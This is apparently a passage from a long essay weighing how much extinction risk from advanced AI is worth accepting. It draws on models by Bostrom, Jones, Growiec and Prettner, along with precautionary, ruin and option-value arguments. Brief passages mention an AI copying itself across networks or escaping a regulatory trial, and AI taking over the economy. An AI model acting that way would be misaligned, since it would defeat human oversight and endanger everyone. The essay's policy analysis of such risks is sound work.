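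The models assume that somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom stresses that nobody has such control, and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research underground or into the military, or starting as a short moratorium and hardening into a permanent ban. He also advises hurrying before any pause, but says much less about how that could go wrong. Competition might make it impossible to pause before launch.

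### People who do not exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled that Bostrom, a philosopher known for defending the interests of future generations, leaves them out of his model. He thinks that counting only existing people lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as the mere result of a calculation. He adds that existing people care about what happens after they die, so a model of their interests should include this.

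Bostrom discusses concern for other people who are alive, but not concern about whether later generations will exist. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren may want an earlier one for her sake, and he suspects that these wishes roughly cancel out.

Bostrom told critics online that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so it is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, as their modest spending on climate change and nuclear waste suggests. This describes governments fairly, but it is an odd standard for a decision that could end humanity. Governments may neglect the future because voters do, and most voters have never had to decide whether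 humanity should continue.

The omission matters a great deal to the result. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for another 10,000 years. That is a further 10,000 years of life for each person alive now, and extinction would destroy all of it. If those years count equally, the condition for launching becomes:

(1 − x) × (1,400 + 10,000) > 40 + 10,000

The limit falls from 97 percent to 12 percent. If humanity would otherwise last 100,000 years, the limit is 1.3 percent.

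Even a little concern for future generations justifies a longer wait. In the example with a 50 percent initial risk that falls by 5 percent a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect later generations could wait about 22 years instead of 9. That would lower the risk at launch from about 32 percent to about 16 percent. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

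### Who agrees to the operation?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent even though a launch would impose the operation on everyone. Requiring every person on earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Surveys might prove him wrong, but it would be strange to defend a gamble as being in people's interests without asking them.

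A defender of Bostrom could reply that refusing to build superintelligence also imposes something on people who did not agree to it: death from diseases it might have cured. Neither choice, then, has everybody's consent. But the two are not quite alike, because a launch would expose healthy people to a new danger, whereas someone who dies of an incurable disease has usually not been killed by a government's decision.

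Averages can also hide who gains. Suppose only one person in ten received the life-extending treatment, while everyone else still had 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the simple model would allow a 77 percent risk of extinction. At that risk, the nine in ten without the treatment would lose 31 of their 40 expected years and gain nothing.

A similar objection concerns plans that are certain to kill people. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore gives the same score to a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and to a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom has replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks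 are acceptable. He also sees a possible moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing a technology to develop. The reply is reasonable, but it means that people cannot use the 97 percent figure to decide what to do.

People's interests differ even when they share the benefits equally. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. By Jones's formula, at a risk aversion of 2 and 10 percent growth, someone with half the average American consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent, while someone with twice the average should refuse anything above about 0.8 percent. The people who run AI companies are rich, so by this formula they should be among the most cautious. Perhaps they expect a larger share of the gains, think the danger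 is smaller, or like risk more than other people do.

None of these models includes an outcome worse than death. If superintelligence could also trap people in lasting misery or servitude, the highest extinction risk worth accepting would be lower in every model.

### A much stricter answer

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers a benevolent planner who decides whether to let AI take over the economy. The takeover could raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, but it could also cause immediate extinction. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner should accept the takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. With logarithmic utility, the limit is about 45 percent, and with a risk aversion of 2 it is about 0.001 percent.

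They also consider disasters that come later. In the main case, the planner should accept even certain extinction if it is at least 196 years away, because discounting makes the loss small by then. But if the yearly danger keeps rising as people get richer, the planner should never allow the takeover.

The 0.28 percent is far below Jones's figures mainly because Growiec and Prettner set the zero point of utility, where life has no value, at a bare subsistence level of consumption. Their published results fit their formula only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, as if an American could survive on roughly a dollar a year. People that far above subsistence are already so close to the ceiling on utility that faster growth can hardly help them. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, the same formula would give a limit of about 6 percent. Jones's approach is more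 convincing here because he infers the value of life from what people pay to reduce their risk of dying.

Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that they may be far more willing to take risks than most people. Because the acceptable risk depends heavily on risk aversion, much of the dispute over consent is also about whose risk aversion to use.

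The models are more consistent with each other than they appear from their headline numbers. Extra consumption alone justifies only a small risk of extinction if utility has a ceiling, but large gains in health can justify a much larger one. Growiec and Prettner leave health gains out of their main calculations but accept that such gains would make the gamble more attractive. Over a wide range of risk estimates, whether the gamble is worth taking depends more on these assumptions than on the estimate itself. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 percent. That is just above the highest acceptable risk for 10 percent growth in Jones's model when risk aversion is 2, but far below the limit if AI also halves mortality. It is also well below Bostrom's limit of 97 percent, but above the limit of 1.3 percent that applies if people also count the next 100,000 years.

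### Paying for a safer gamble

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a death risk of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head.

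His main example assumes a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction, ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. In the March 2025 draft, he concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for ten years, even if future generations do not count. If people give some weight to one future generation the size of today's population, the figure rises to 29.5 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of them.

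These percentages appear too high. By Jones's estimate, removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth about 60 percent of one year's output, or 6 percent a year for ten years. In the main example, removing two-thirds of that risk takes more than one and a half years' output. The model seems to treat the cost of ten years of spending as if it were the cost of one. If this were corrected, spending a year's output would buy a reduction in risk worth only about 30 percent of a year's output, and the programme would not pay for itself unless the calculation included future generations or the spending reduced risk by more.

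Growiec and Prettner get even larger figures. With logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because the model assumes growth of 30 percent a year, so people would regain their old living standard in about seven years. If growth were slower, the sacrifice would be much harder to justify.

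The basic reasoning about safety spending holds despite these problems. If a life is valued at $10 million, a measure that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10,000 to each American, or more than $3 trillion in total. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but some further measures would probably be worth their cost even to people who care only about those now alive. We can't say how many without knowing how much risk a given sum removes, and Jones had to assume that figure.

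## Does a precautionary rule still apply when the benefits are also enormous?

Every calculation of acceptable risk needs a probability of extinction and an estimate of how bad it would be, and nobody has a reliable figure for either. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Its supporters hope to decide without such figures. Their case is good when precaution means giving up little. But if a technology might also bring enormous benefits, precaution could mean losing them, and the strictest rules stop giving usable answers. A narrower rule against repeatedly risking everything still makes sense.

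### Weak and strong rules

The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, critics object that always discounting good news distorts people's picture of the world. Defenders answer that regulators, unlike scientists, should prefer false alarms to missed dangers, much as a computer owner would rather have a virus scanner flag a harmless program than miss a virus. That is a good reason to act cautiously on a forecast, but not to change the forecast itself. Someone who raises a 5 percent risk to 10 percent out of caution, and then also counts the loss double, gives the danger four times its original weight.

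Governments have mostly endorsed a weaker rule. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls weak rules like this trivial because everyone already accepts them, but this one excludes an excuse that officials have used. Regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. The rule doesn't specify how much officials should spend or what they should forbid.

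Strong precautionary rules shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead. The best-known example, a statement agreed on by scientists, lawyers and environmentalists in 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin, does not mention costs. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, also describes a "super-strong" rule that forbids an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, this demands more certainty than a criminal court needs to convict, and most supporters would accept a lower standard of proof. Requiring developers to show that a product is safe gives them a reason to study its dangers, which they may prefer not to do if it counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

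In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein opposes strong precautionary rules but argues that regulators who cannot assign probabilities may reasonably guard against a catastrophic worst outcome, provided that they also consider what would be lost by taking the precaution. For a technology with an enormous upside, those losses could determine whether the precaution is justified.

### When both choices could be catastrophic

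Sunstein's main objection to strong rules is that they forbid everything. If regulators must act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence, they must also act against the risks of their own regulations. The philosopher Neil Manson argues that limiting the rule to catastrophes does not solve the problem, because any precaution might itself lead to one. For example, a ban on advanced AI might leave people without a vaccine in a deadly pandemic.

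Anyone can invent a story like that about any precaution, so a mere possibility cannot be enough to trigger the rule. Hopster reports that scholars of the subject seem to agree on this and reserve precaution for realistic threats. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, under which a version of the rule is acceptable only if it does not forbid the precaution it recommends.

Defenders also reply that the harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Early limits on asbestos would have saved many lives, though they would have required finding other materials. But this reply is much weaker for AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes Sunstein's description of the hardest cases, in which an activity has large benefits, a catastrophic worst outcome and a probability of disaster that nobody can specify. AI fits this description, and the site concludes that the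 precautionary principle probably offers little help in judging whether to develop it.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because a rule aimed only at extinction can pass Steel's test. Refusing to build advanced AI would cause extinction only if something else also happened, such as a plague that nothing but AI could stop, while building it could cause extinction more directly. Most of the likely harm from refusal is illness that continues and wealth that people never gain. These losses could be huge, but they are not extinction. A rule that counts any very large loss as a catastrophe is much harder to apply, because both choices may fail it.

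### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Philosophers often express precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a simple case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. A person following maximin would take the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, though hardly anyone would choose that way in general.

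Stephen Gardiner (2004), a philosopher who works on climate ethics, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls. The people choosing must lack reliable probabilities, or have good reason to doubt the ones they have. They must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner later added that the threats must be realistic.

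Gardiner argues that climate change plausibly meets these conditions. Economists had estimated that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 percent of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's illustration that a permanent loss of this size would delay a doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. People can reasonably care little about a two-year delay in getting richer when the alternative may be a catastrophe.

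Few people could say they care little about everything that optimists expect from AI. People who are already comfortable may care little about extra money if utility has a ceiling, as in some of Jones's models, but someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about a cure. The minimum that maximin guarantees is also unacceptable to that patient, which is the point of Bostrom's comparison with surgery.

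Gardiner's rule can still settle some decisions about AI. If a new system would make office work slightly easier but could help terrorists design a pathogen, the gain is small enough to ignore. If the system had a good chance of ending most diseases, the rule would not apply, and people would have to compare the gain with the risk in some other way. Critics of Gardiner point out that supporters of strong precaution want a rule that covers many more cases than his does. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that any single decision rule can capture what precaution means.

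### Building, holding back and building in stages

Suppose a society can build a technology at once, hold back, or build it in stages, and the technology will turn out to be either safe or dangerous. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances.

| Option | If safe | If dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
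| Build at once | +100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Build in stages | +60 | −10 | −10 | 40 |

Under maximin, the society holds back, because 0 is the best of the worst outcomes. Under minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, the society builds in stages, with building at once and holding back tied for second. Under expected value, the choice depends on the probability that the technology is safe. Holding back is best below 14 percent, building at once is best above 69 percent, and building in stages is best in between.

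If the upside were a hundred times larger, a safe technology would be worth 10,000 if people built it at once and 6,000 if they built it in stages. Maximin would still favour holding back, however large the benefit. Under minimax regret, a large enough upside can determine the choice. The largest regret would be 10,000 for holding back, 4,000 for building in stages and only 100 for building at once, so the rule would favour building at once. If the losses also grew a hundredfold, it would favour building in stages again.

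Another awkward feature of minimax regret is that adding an option the society would reject can change its choice between the others. Suppose the original table had a fourth option that loses 200 if the technology is safe and gains 95 if it is dangerous. The rule never selects this option, because its largest regret is 300. But adding it raises the largest regret of building in stages to 105, while that of holding back stays at 100, so the society should now hold back instead of building in stages.

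The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the example of a dying lake to show that even cautious people can disagree about which choice is the precaution. A chemical might save the lake, might make no difference because the lake would recover anyway, or might fail. It would also harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst possible outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without. Maximin therefore favours leaving the lake alone, and Hansson agrees that this is the cautious choice. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the largest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule because it counts lost benefits.

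Neither rule uses probabilities, but Grace argues that a choice can still imply one. In the original table, a government that maximised expected value would hold back only if it thought the chance of safety was below 14 percent. Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that American agencies should compare costs and benefits even for catastrophic risks. But because the results can depend on tiny chances of huge losses, he would also require agencies to explain their reasons in words.

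### The argument from ruin

Expected value can lead to disaster when people take the same risk repeatedly. Suppose a gamble has a 51 percent chance of doubling everything a society has and a 49 percent chance of destroying it all. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After 100 rounds:

expected value = 1.02^100 ≈ 7.2 times the starting amount

chance of survival = 0.51^100 ≈ 6 in 10^30

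The expected value is high only because a society that won every round would have about 10^30 times what it started with. If utility is proportional to wealth, a society that maximises expected utility will accept every round and almost certainly lose everything. A society that could stake 2 percent of its remaining wealth each round would still have about 13 percent left after losing 100 rounds in a row.

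Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base a precautionary rule on this problem of ruin. If a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin seems reasonable once, it should seem just as reasonable the next time. After 10,000 such risks, the chance of ruin is 63 percent, and it approaches certainty as more are taken. They would therefore forbid any action suspected of risking severe harm to the whole system unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe.

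"The Precautionary Principle," a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, does not apply its rule to ordinary dangers. A person who crosses the road carelessly may die, but the mistake does not spread to everyone else. The paper supports standard cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, because an accident would do mostly local damage. But it calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably and breed with wild plants. By the same test, an error in one hospital's diagnostic software is a local risk, while an AI that could copy itself across the world's computer networks is a systemic one.

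Under a ruin-based precautionary rule, enormous benefits don't change the conclusion, because the rule counts the harm of ruin as infinite, since it lasts forever, and any gain as finite. But gains can last too. If AI protected humanity from later disasters, its benefits would extend over the same future that extinction would destroy. The rule also fails if every option carries some risk of ruin, because it would then forbid all of them.

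The argument that repeated risks add up is more convincing than the appeal to infinity, although repeated risks do not always lead to certain ruin. If the first risk is 5 percent and each later risk is half the one before, the total chance of ruin stays below 10 percent. Repetition is most dangerous when people keep taking risks of about the same size or larger.

### Is AI one bet or many?

If the whole danger of AI lies in creating the first superintelligence, and a safe one would remove the danger for good, people take the risk only once, and the question is whether the gain justifies it. But if each new generation of models carries its own risk, even small risks add up. With an independent 5 percent risk for each of 100 releases, the chance of surviving them all is 0.6 percent.

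But the risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI can never cause extinction and a 50 percent chance that each release carries a 10 percent risk of causing it. The risk of the first release is again 5 percent, but the chance of surviving 100 releases is now about 50 percent. If people survived ten releases, they should raise their estimate of the chance that AI is harmless from 50 to 74 percent.

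Surviving a technology so far is some evidence that it is safe. Taleb and colleagues compare people who infer safety from survival to someone who thinks Russian roulette is safe because the gun did not fire last time, which is too strong as a general claim. But survival is weak evidence for AI, because new models can do things that earlier ones could not. For example, a thousand harmless conversations with a chatbot reveal little about the safety of a system that can run a laboratory.

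Developing AI probably involves several linked bets, since many companies are building it and each plans to build more powerful systems. One company's safe superintelligence would not end the danger unless it also stopped others from building an unsafe one. A developer that calls the risk of its next model acceptable should say how many more risks of that size it expects people to take. If society were willing to accept a total risk of 5 percent over 20 releases with equal and independent risks, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.26 percent.

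### Can the benefits prevent the harms?

Tristan Harris argues that AI's downsides can end its upsides, but its upsides cannot prevent its downsides. If so, caution would be justified even without precise probabilities. But his argument depends heavily on the example. A cancer drug cannot stop an engineered plague, but a vaccine might, and AI could help design the vaccine. The same skill that helps an attacker find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it. Kaivanto cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who expects AI to magnify economic, political and physical risks but also to be an important tool for managing them.

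Timing still gives the attacker an advantage. A vaccine stops a plague only if people can make and distribute it in time, and finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. So Harris is right that benefits do not automatically prevent harms, though he is wrong if he means that they never can.

In the interview published by The Singju Post, Harris also asks whether 15 percent growth matters more than a cyberattack on the financial system, but he doesn't say how likely each is. A technology that was certain to bring the growth and had a one in a billion chance of causing the attack would be worth the risk for most people.

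Harris's argument also applies to dangers unrelated to AI. A nuclear war, an asteroid or a natural pandemic could wipe out everything people value, including the benefits of doing without AI. To use invented figures, suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, or 9.5 percent over a century. Building AI carries a one-time 3 percent risk of extinction, but a safe AI would cut the risk from other dangers to 0.02 percent a year. The total risk over the century is then 4.9 percent with AI, so someone who cared only about avoiding extinction should build it, but should refuse if the risk from building it were above 7.7 percent. An aversion to ruin can therefore be a reason to take a risk. The choice would be different if people could also make AI safer by waiting.

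Taleb and colleagues dismiss a similar argument for genetically modified crops. They say that citing famine as a reason to grow the crops is like recommending Russian roulette as a way out of poverty. They blame hunger mainly on bad policy, and note that the United States was turning more than 40 percent of its corn into fuel. Their reply is strong when the existing danger is limited and has safer solutions, but it doesn't help much with a danger like an asteroid, which also threatens ruin.

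They also warn that intervening against one danger may create another, and recommend stopping the activity that causes the original danger where possible. By that reasoning, stopping risky virus research is better than building a powerful AI to deal with accidents from that research. But people cannot prevent natural pandemics that way. The case for AI as protection is therefore strongest for threats that people cannot remove and that safer tools, including narrower AI, cannot handle.

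### Should innovation be the default?

Supporters of the proactionary principle start from the opposite presumption. The philosopher Max More, who proposed it in the 2000s, defends people's freedom to experiment and wants anyone who proposes a restriction to count the opportunities it would destroy. Rupert Read, a co-author of the paper on ruin, objects in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* that the principle's supporters treat risk as something humanity should seek out, and that a society that keeps doing so is certain to end in ruin. Like that paper's argument, his objection is strong against repeated gambles with extinction but not against experiments whose failures stay small. Counting lost opportunities is sensible in either case.

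The innovation principle is a milder idea that an industry group began promoting in the European Union in 2013. In its weak form, officials should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. In a stronger American version, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues that speculative fears should not hold back concrete benefits. Like the strongest precautionary rules, this version is flawed because it gives almost no weight to one kind of mistake.

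Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible, since both require officials to count the cost of banning something harmless and the cost of allowing something harmful. He compares the two expected costs in a ratio:

cost ratio = (chance of being harmless × benefit lost by a ban) / (chance of being harmful × damage if allowed)

If the available science cannot distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones, officials should ban the technology when the ratio is below 1 and allow it when the ratio is above 1. If science can partly distinguish them, officials should wait and monitor when the ratio is in a middle range.

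Suppose a technology has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of doing damage worth 1,000. If a ban would sacrifice benefits worth 10 in the harmless case, the ratio of expected benefits lost to expected damage avoided is 9.5/50, or 0.19, which favours a ban. If the benefits are worth 1,000, the ratio is 19, which favours permission. If the damage is also a hundred times greater, the ratio falls back to 0.19. So when the possible benefits and damage are both enormous, neither a ban nor permission should be the default.

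Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. A sandbox could work well for a medical chatbot, because officials could stop the trial after a few mistakes, but it would be far less reassuring for an AI whose worst failure would be escaping the trial.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who reject basing policy on estimates of extinction risk, also reject strong precaution. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. Electric power did not show up clearly in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, partly because owners had to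 redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea.

They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Laboratories that make genetic material to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments could help hospitals and power grids find and repair software flaws, set up early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. These measures would be useful whether or not AI ever threatens human existence.

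Narayanan and Kapoor are much more sceptical of efforts to restrict who can have powerful AI. Such limits could leave a few companies in control of the technology, and if many products relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. AI has no bottleneck as hard to get around, and the methods for building it are widely known.

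The United States government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case is a good warning that officials may underestimate how much good a restriction will prevent. It is a weaker guide to AI, because nobody seriously expected encryption to cause extinction.

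They accept that restricting access to advanced systems may help by giving defenders more time. But they expect the delay to last only months, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed ones. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires money and cooperation between many agencies. A fair comparison would therefore set the resilience that governments are likely to achieve against the restrictions they are likely to enforce.

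The harder problem arises if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about superintelligence. They concede that promoting competition and open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but no government can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Resilience is also useless after extinction, although it may keep a smaller disaster from leading to extinction.

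Some of their proposals do not depend on their view of AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* strongly rejects that view but suggests their policy conclusions may be correct for nearly the opposite reason. If AI is unusually dangerous, it is especially important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks. People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore agree to protect hospitals and screen orders for genetic material. They have much less reason to agree on openly releasing the most capable models, because the benefits are greatest if AI is a normal technology and the harm could be permanent if it is not.

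## When is waiting worth its cost?

A government that can't tell whether advanced AI is an ordinary technology or a deadly one may be able to wait for better evidence before deciding. Waiting is usually worthwhile when a step is hard to undo and people have a fair chance of learning something that would change their minds. It can be a mistake when the evidence comes only from using the technology, or when people die for lack of it in the meantime.

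### The value of keeping a choice open

The basic result comes from two 1974 papers on nature conservation, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. A society can postpone building a dam, but it cannot recover the valley once the dam has flooded it. If people will know more about the valley's worth in ten years, leaving it alone has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this option value or, more precisely, quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about average results should count it.

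Suppose that deploying a new AI system has a 60 percent chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 40 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, and that nobody can withdraw the system afterwards. Deploying it now has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20, so a plain calculation favours going ahead. Waiting a few years would shrink every later gain and loss by a tenth, but would give people a probability q of finding out whether the system is safe. If they learn that it is safe, they deploy it and gain 90. If they learn that it is dangerous, they refuse it and lose nothing. If they learn nothing, they deploy it anyway, for an expected value of 18. Waiting is therefore worth:

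q × (0.6 × 90) + (1 − q) × 18 = 0.9 × (20 + 40q)

Waiting is worth more than deploying now, which is worth 20, whenever q is above about 6 percent. The 40 in the formula is the expected loss that people avoid if they learn the truth in time (0.4 × 100). If they were certain to learn it, waiting would be worth 54, nearly three times as much as deploying now.

Larger stakes do not by themselves strengthen the case for waiting. If the gain and the loss were both a million times larger, the threshold would still be about 6 percent. If only the gain rose, to 10,000, deploying now would be worth 5,960 and waiting at most 5,400, so deploying now would be better. If only the loss rose to 10,000, deploying now would be worth −3,940, and any chance of learning would make waiting the best choice.

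Waiting also helps when two very large values nearly cancel. In the earlier example of a technology with a 5 percent chance of a wonderful future and a 5 percent chance of extinction, the expected value was 59 if extinction counted as −9,000 and −41 if it counted as −11,000. Suppose, as before, that waiting loses a tenth of the value and may reveal whether extinction would follow. With the −9,000 figure, waiting is better than deploying now if the chance of finding out is above 1.5 percent. With the −11,000 figure, waiting is better than refusing for good if there is any chance of finding out. People who can wait may therefore not need to decide which figure is right.

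But people may lose the opportunity while they wait. If they get nothing when that happens, the value of waiting falls in proportion to the probability of loss. The table uses the first example, where deploying now is worth 20.

| Chance of learning the truth | Value of waiting if the opportunity is safe | Highest acceptable chance of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.8 | none |
| 10% | 21.6 | 7% |
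| 25% | 27 | 26% |
| 50% | 36 | 44% |
| 100% | 54 | 63% |

If there is an even chance of learning the truth and an even chance of losing the opportunity, waiting is worth only 18, so deploying now is the better choice. The result of waiting could also be worse than nothing if a careless rival deployed the system instead.

### When waiting does not pay

If people learn nothing by waiting, or nothing that would change the decision, they lose the tenth and gain nothing. In the example, evidence that lowered the chance of danger from 40 to 30 percent would be useless, because people would deploy the system either way. This is a worry for AI. Concerned and sceptical forecasters looked for questions that could settle their dispute by 2030, but even the answers to the best ones would barely narrow it. Waiting for news may therefore teach people little, but using the time for research or tests could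 teach them more.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If a technology would have saved some of the people who die while society waits, no later decision can bring them back. The OECD similarly notes that in public policy, lost benefits and money spent on specialised equipment can be equally hard to recover. The tenth in the example already includes the losses from delay, so adding a penalty for their permanence would count them twice. But a tenth may be far too low. With an even chance of learning the truth, waiting stops being worthwhile once it destroys half of the technology's value. In Bostrom's models, which count the deaths during a delay, waiting more than a few years is worthwhile only when the initial risk is high.

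The prospect of learning more can justify less caution today, even when the harm is partly irreversible. In 1980, Larry Epstein set out the conditions for this and showed that the 1974 results were special cases. Those results hold when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise linearly with the amount of development. When people can choose how much to develop and benefits are not linear, the prospect of learning may justify either more caution or less.

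The prospect of learning more can favour doing less now. Suppose that pollution has a 20 percent chance of causing damage worth 20. Preventing all of the damage costs 3 today, while preventing half of it in ten years will cost 4. If nobody will ever learn whether the danger is real, society should pay the 3 today, since doing nothing has an expected cost of 4. But if the truth will be known in ten years, society can wait and act only if the danger is real. It then has a 20 percent chance of paying 4 and suffering damage of 10, for an expected cost of 2.8, so waiting is better even though it risks permanent harm.

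Something like this seems to happen in climate economics. Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither Epstein's condition for more caution nor his condition for less. In the working-paper version, *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, they also adapted an existing numerical model and found that, for most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information meant countries should cut emissions less now.

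Other economists think these exceptions are rarer than they look. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that some conditions that earlier writers thought the 1974 result required are sufficient but not necessary. They describe two real exceptions as special cases that are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the result holds widely, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The dispute matters more for deciding how quickly to spread AI through an economy than for an all-or-nothing step, such as publishing a model that nobody can recall.

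### Learning by waiting

Recent models of AI adoption deal with that second kind of decision. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it when:

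extra output per year > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the right side tends to shrink while the left side grows. In the example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage in each is one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table applies the formula to two possible growth rates for the new technology.

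| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption is very slow at first and then speeds up, and it takes longer to finish when the technology grows faster. One reason is that they assume the damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology could do more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of the total. As the growth rate approaches the rate at which people discount the future, the technology's value if no disaster occurs tends to infinity, and adoption falls to zero. An almost unbounded upside is therefore a reason for patience in this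 model, but only because the downside grows with it. If the damage is small compared with the sector's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

The 40 to 60 years are illustrative, and some of the assumptions behind them favour delay. One is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters take a risk for almost no gain. AI that was already much more productive would be worth adopting sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Their reason is that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, which is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for effects on schools or jobs.

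Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from the same disinformation that harms a democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses might come first. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow adoption but leave the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting companies choose freely where the possible harm is small, and keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until there is more evidence that it is safe.

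### Learning by using

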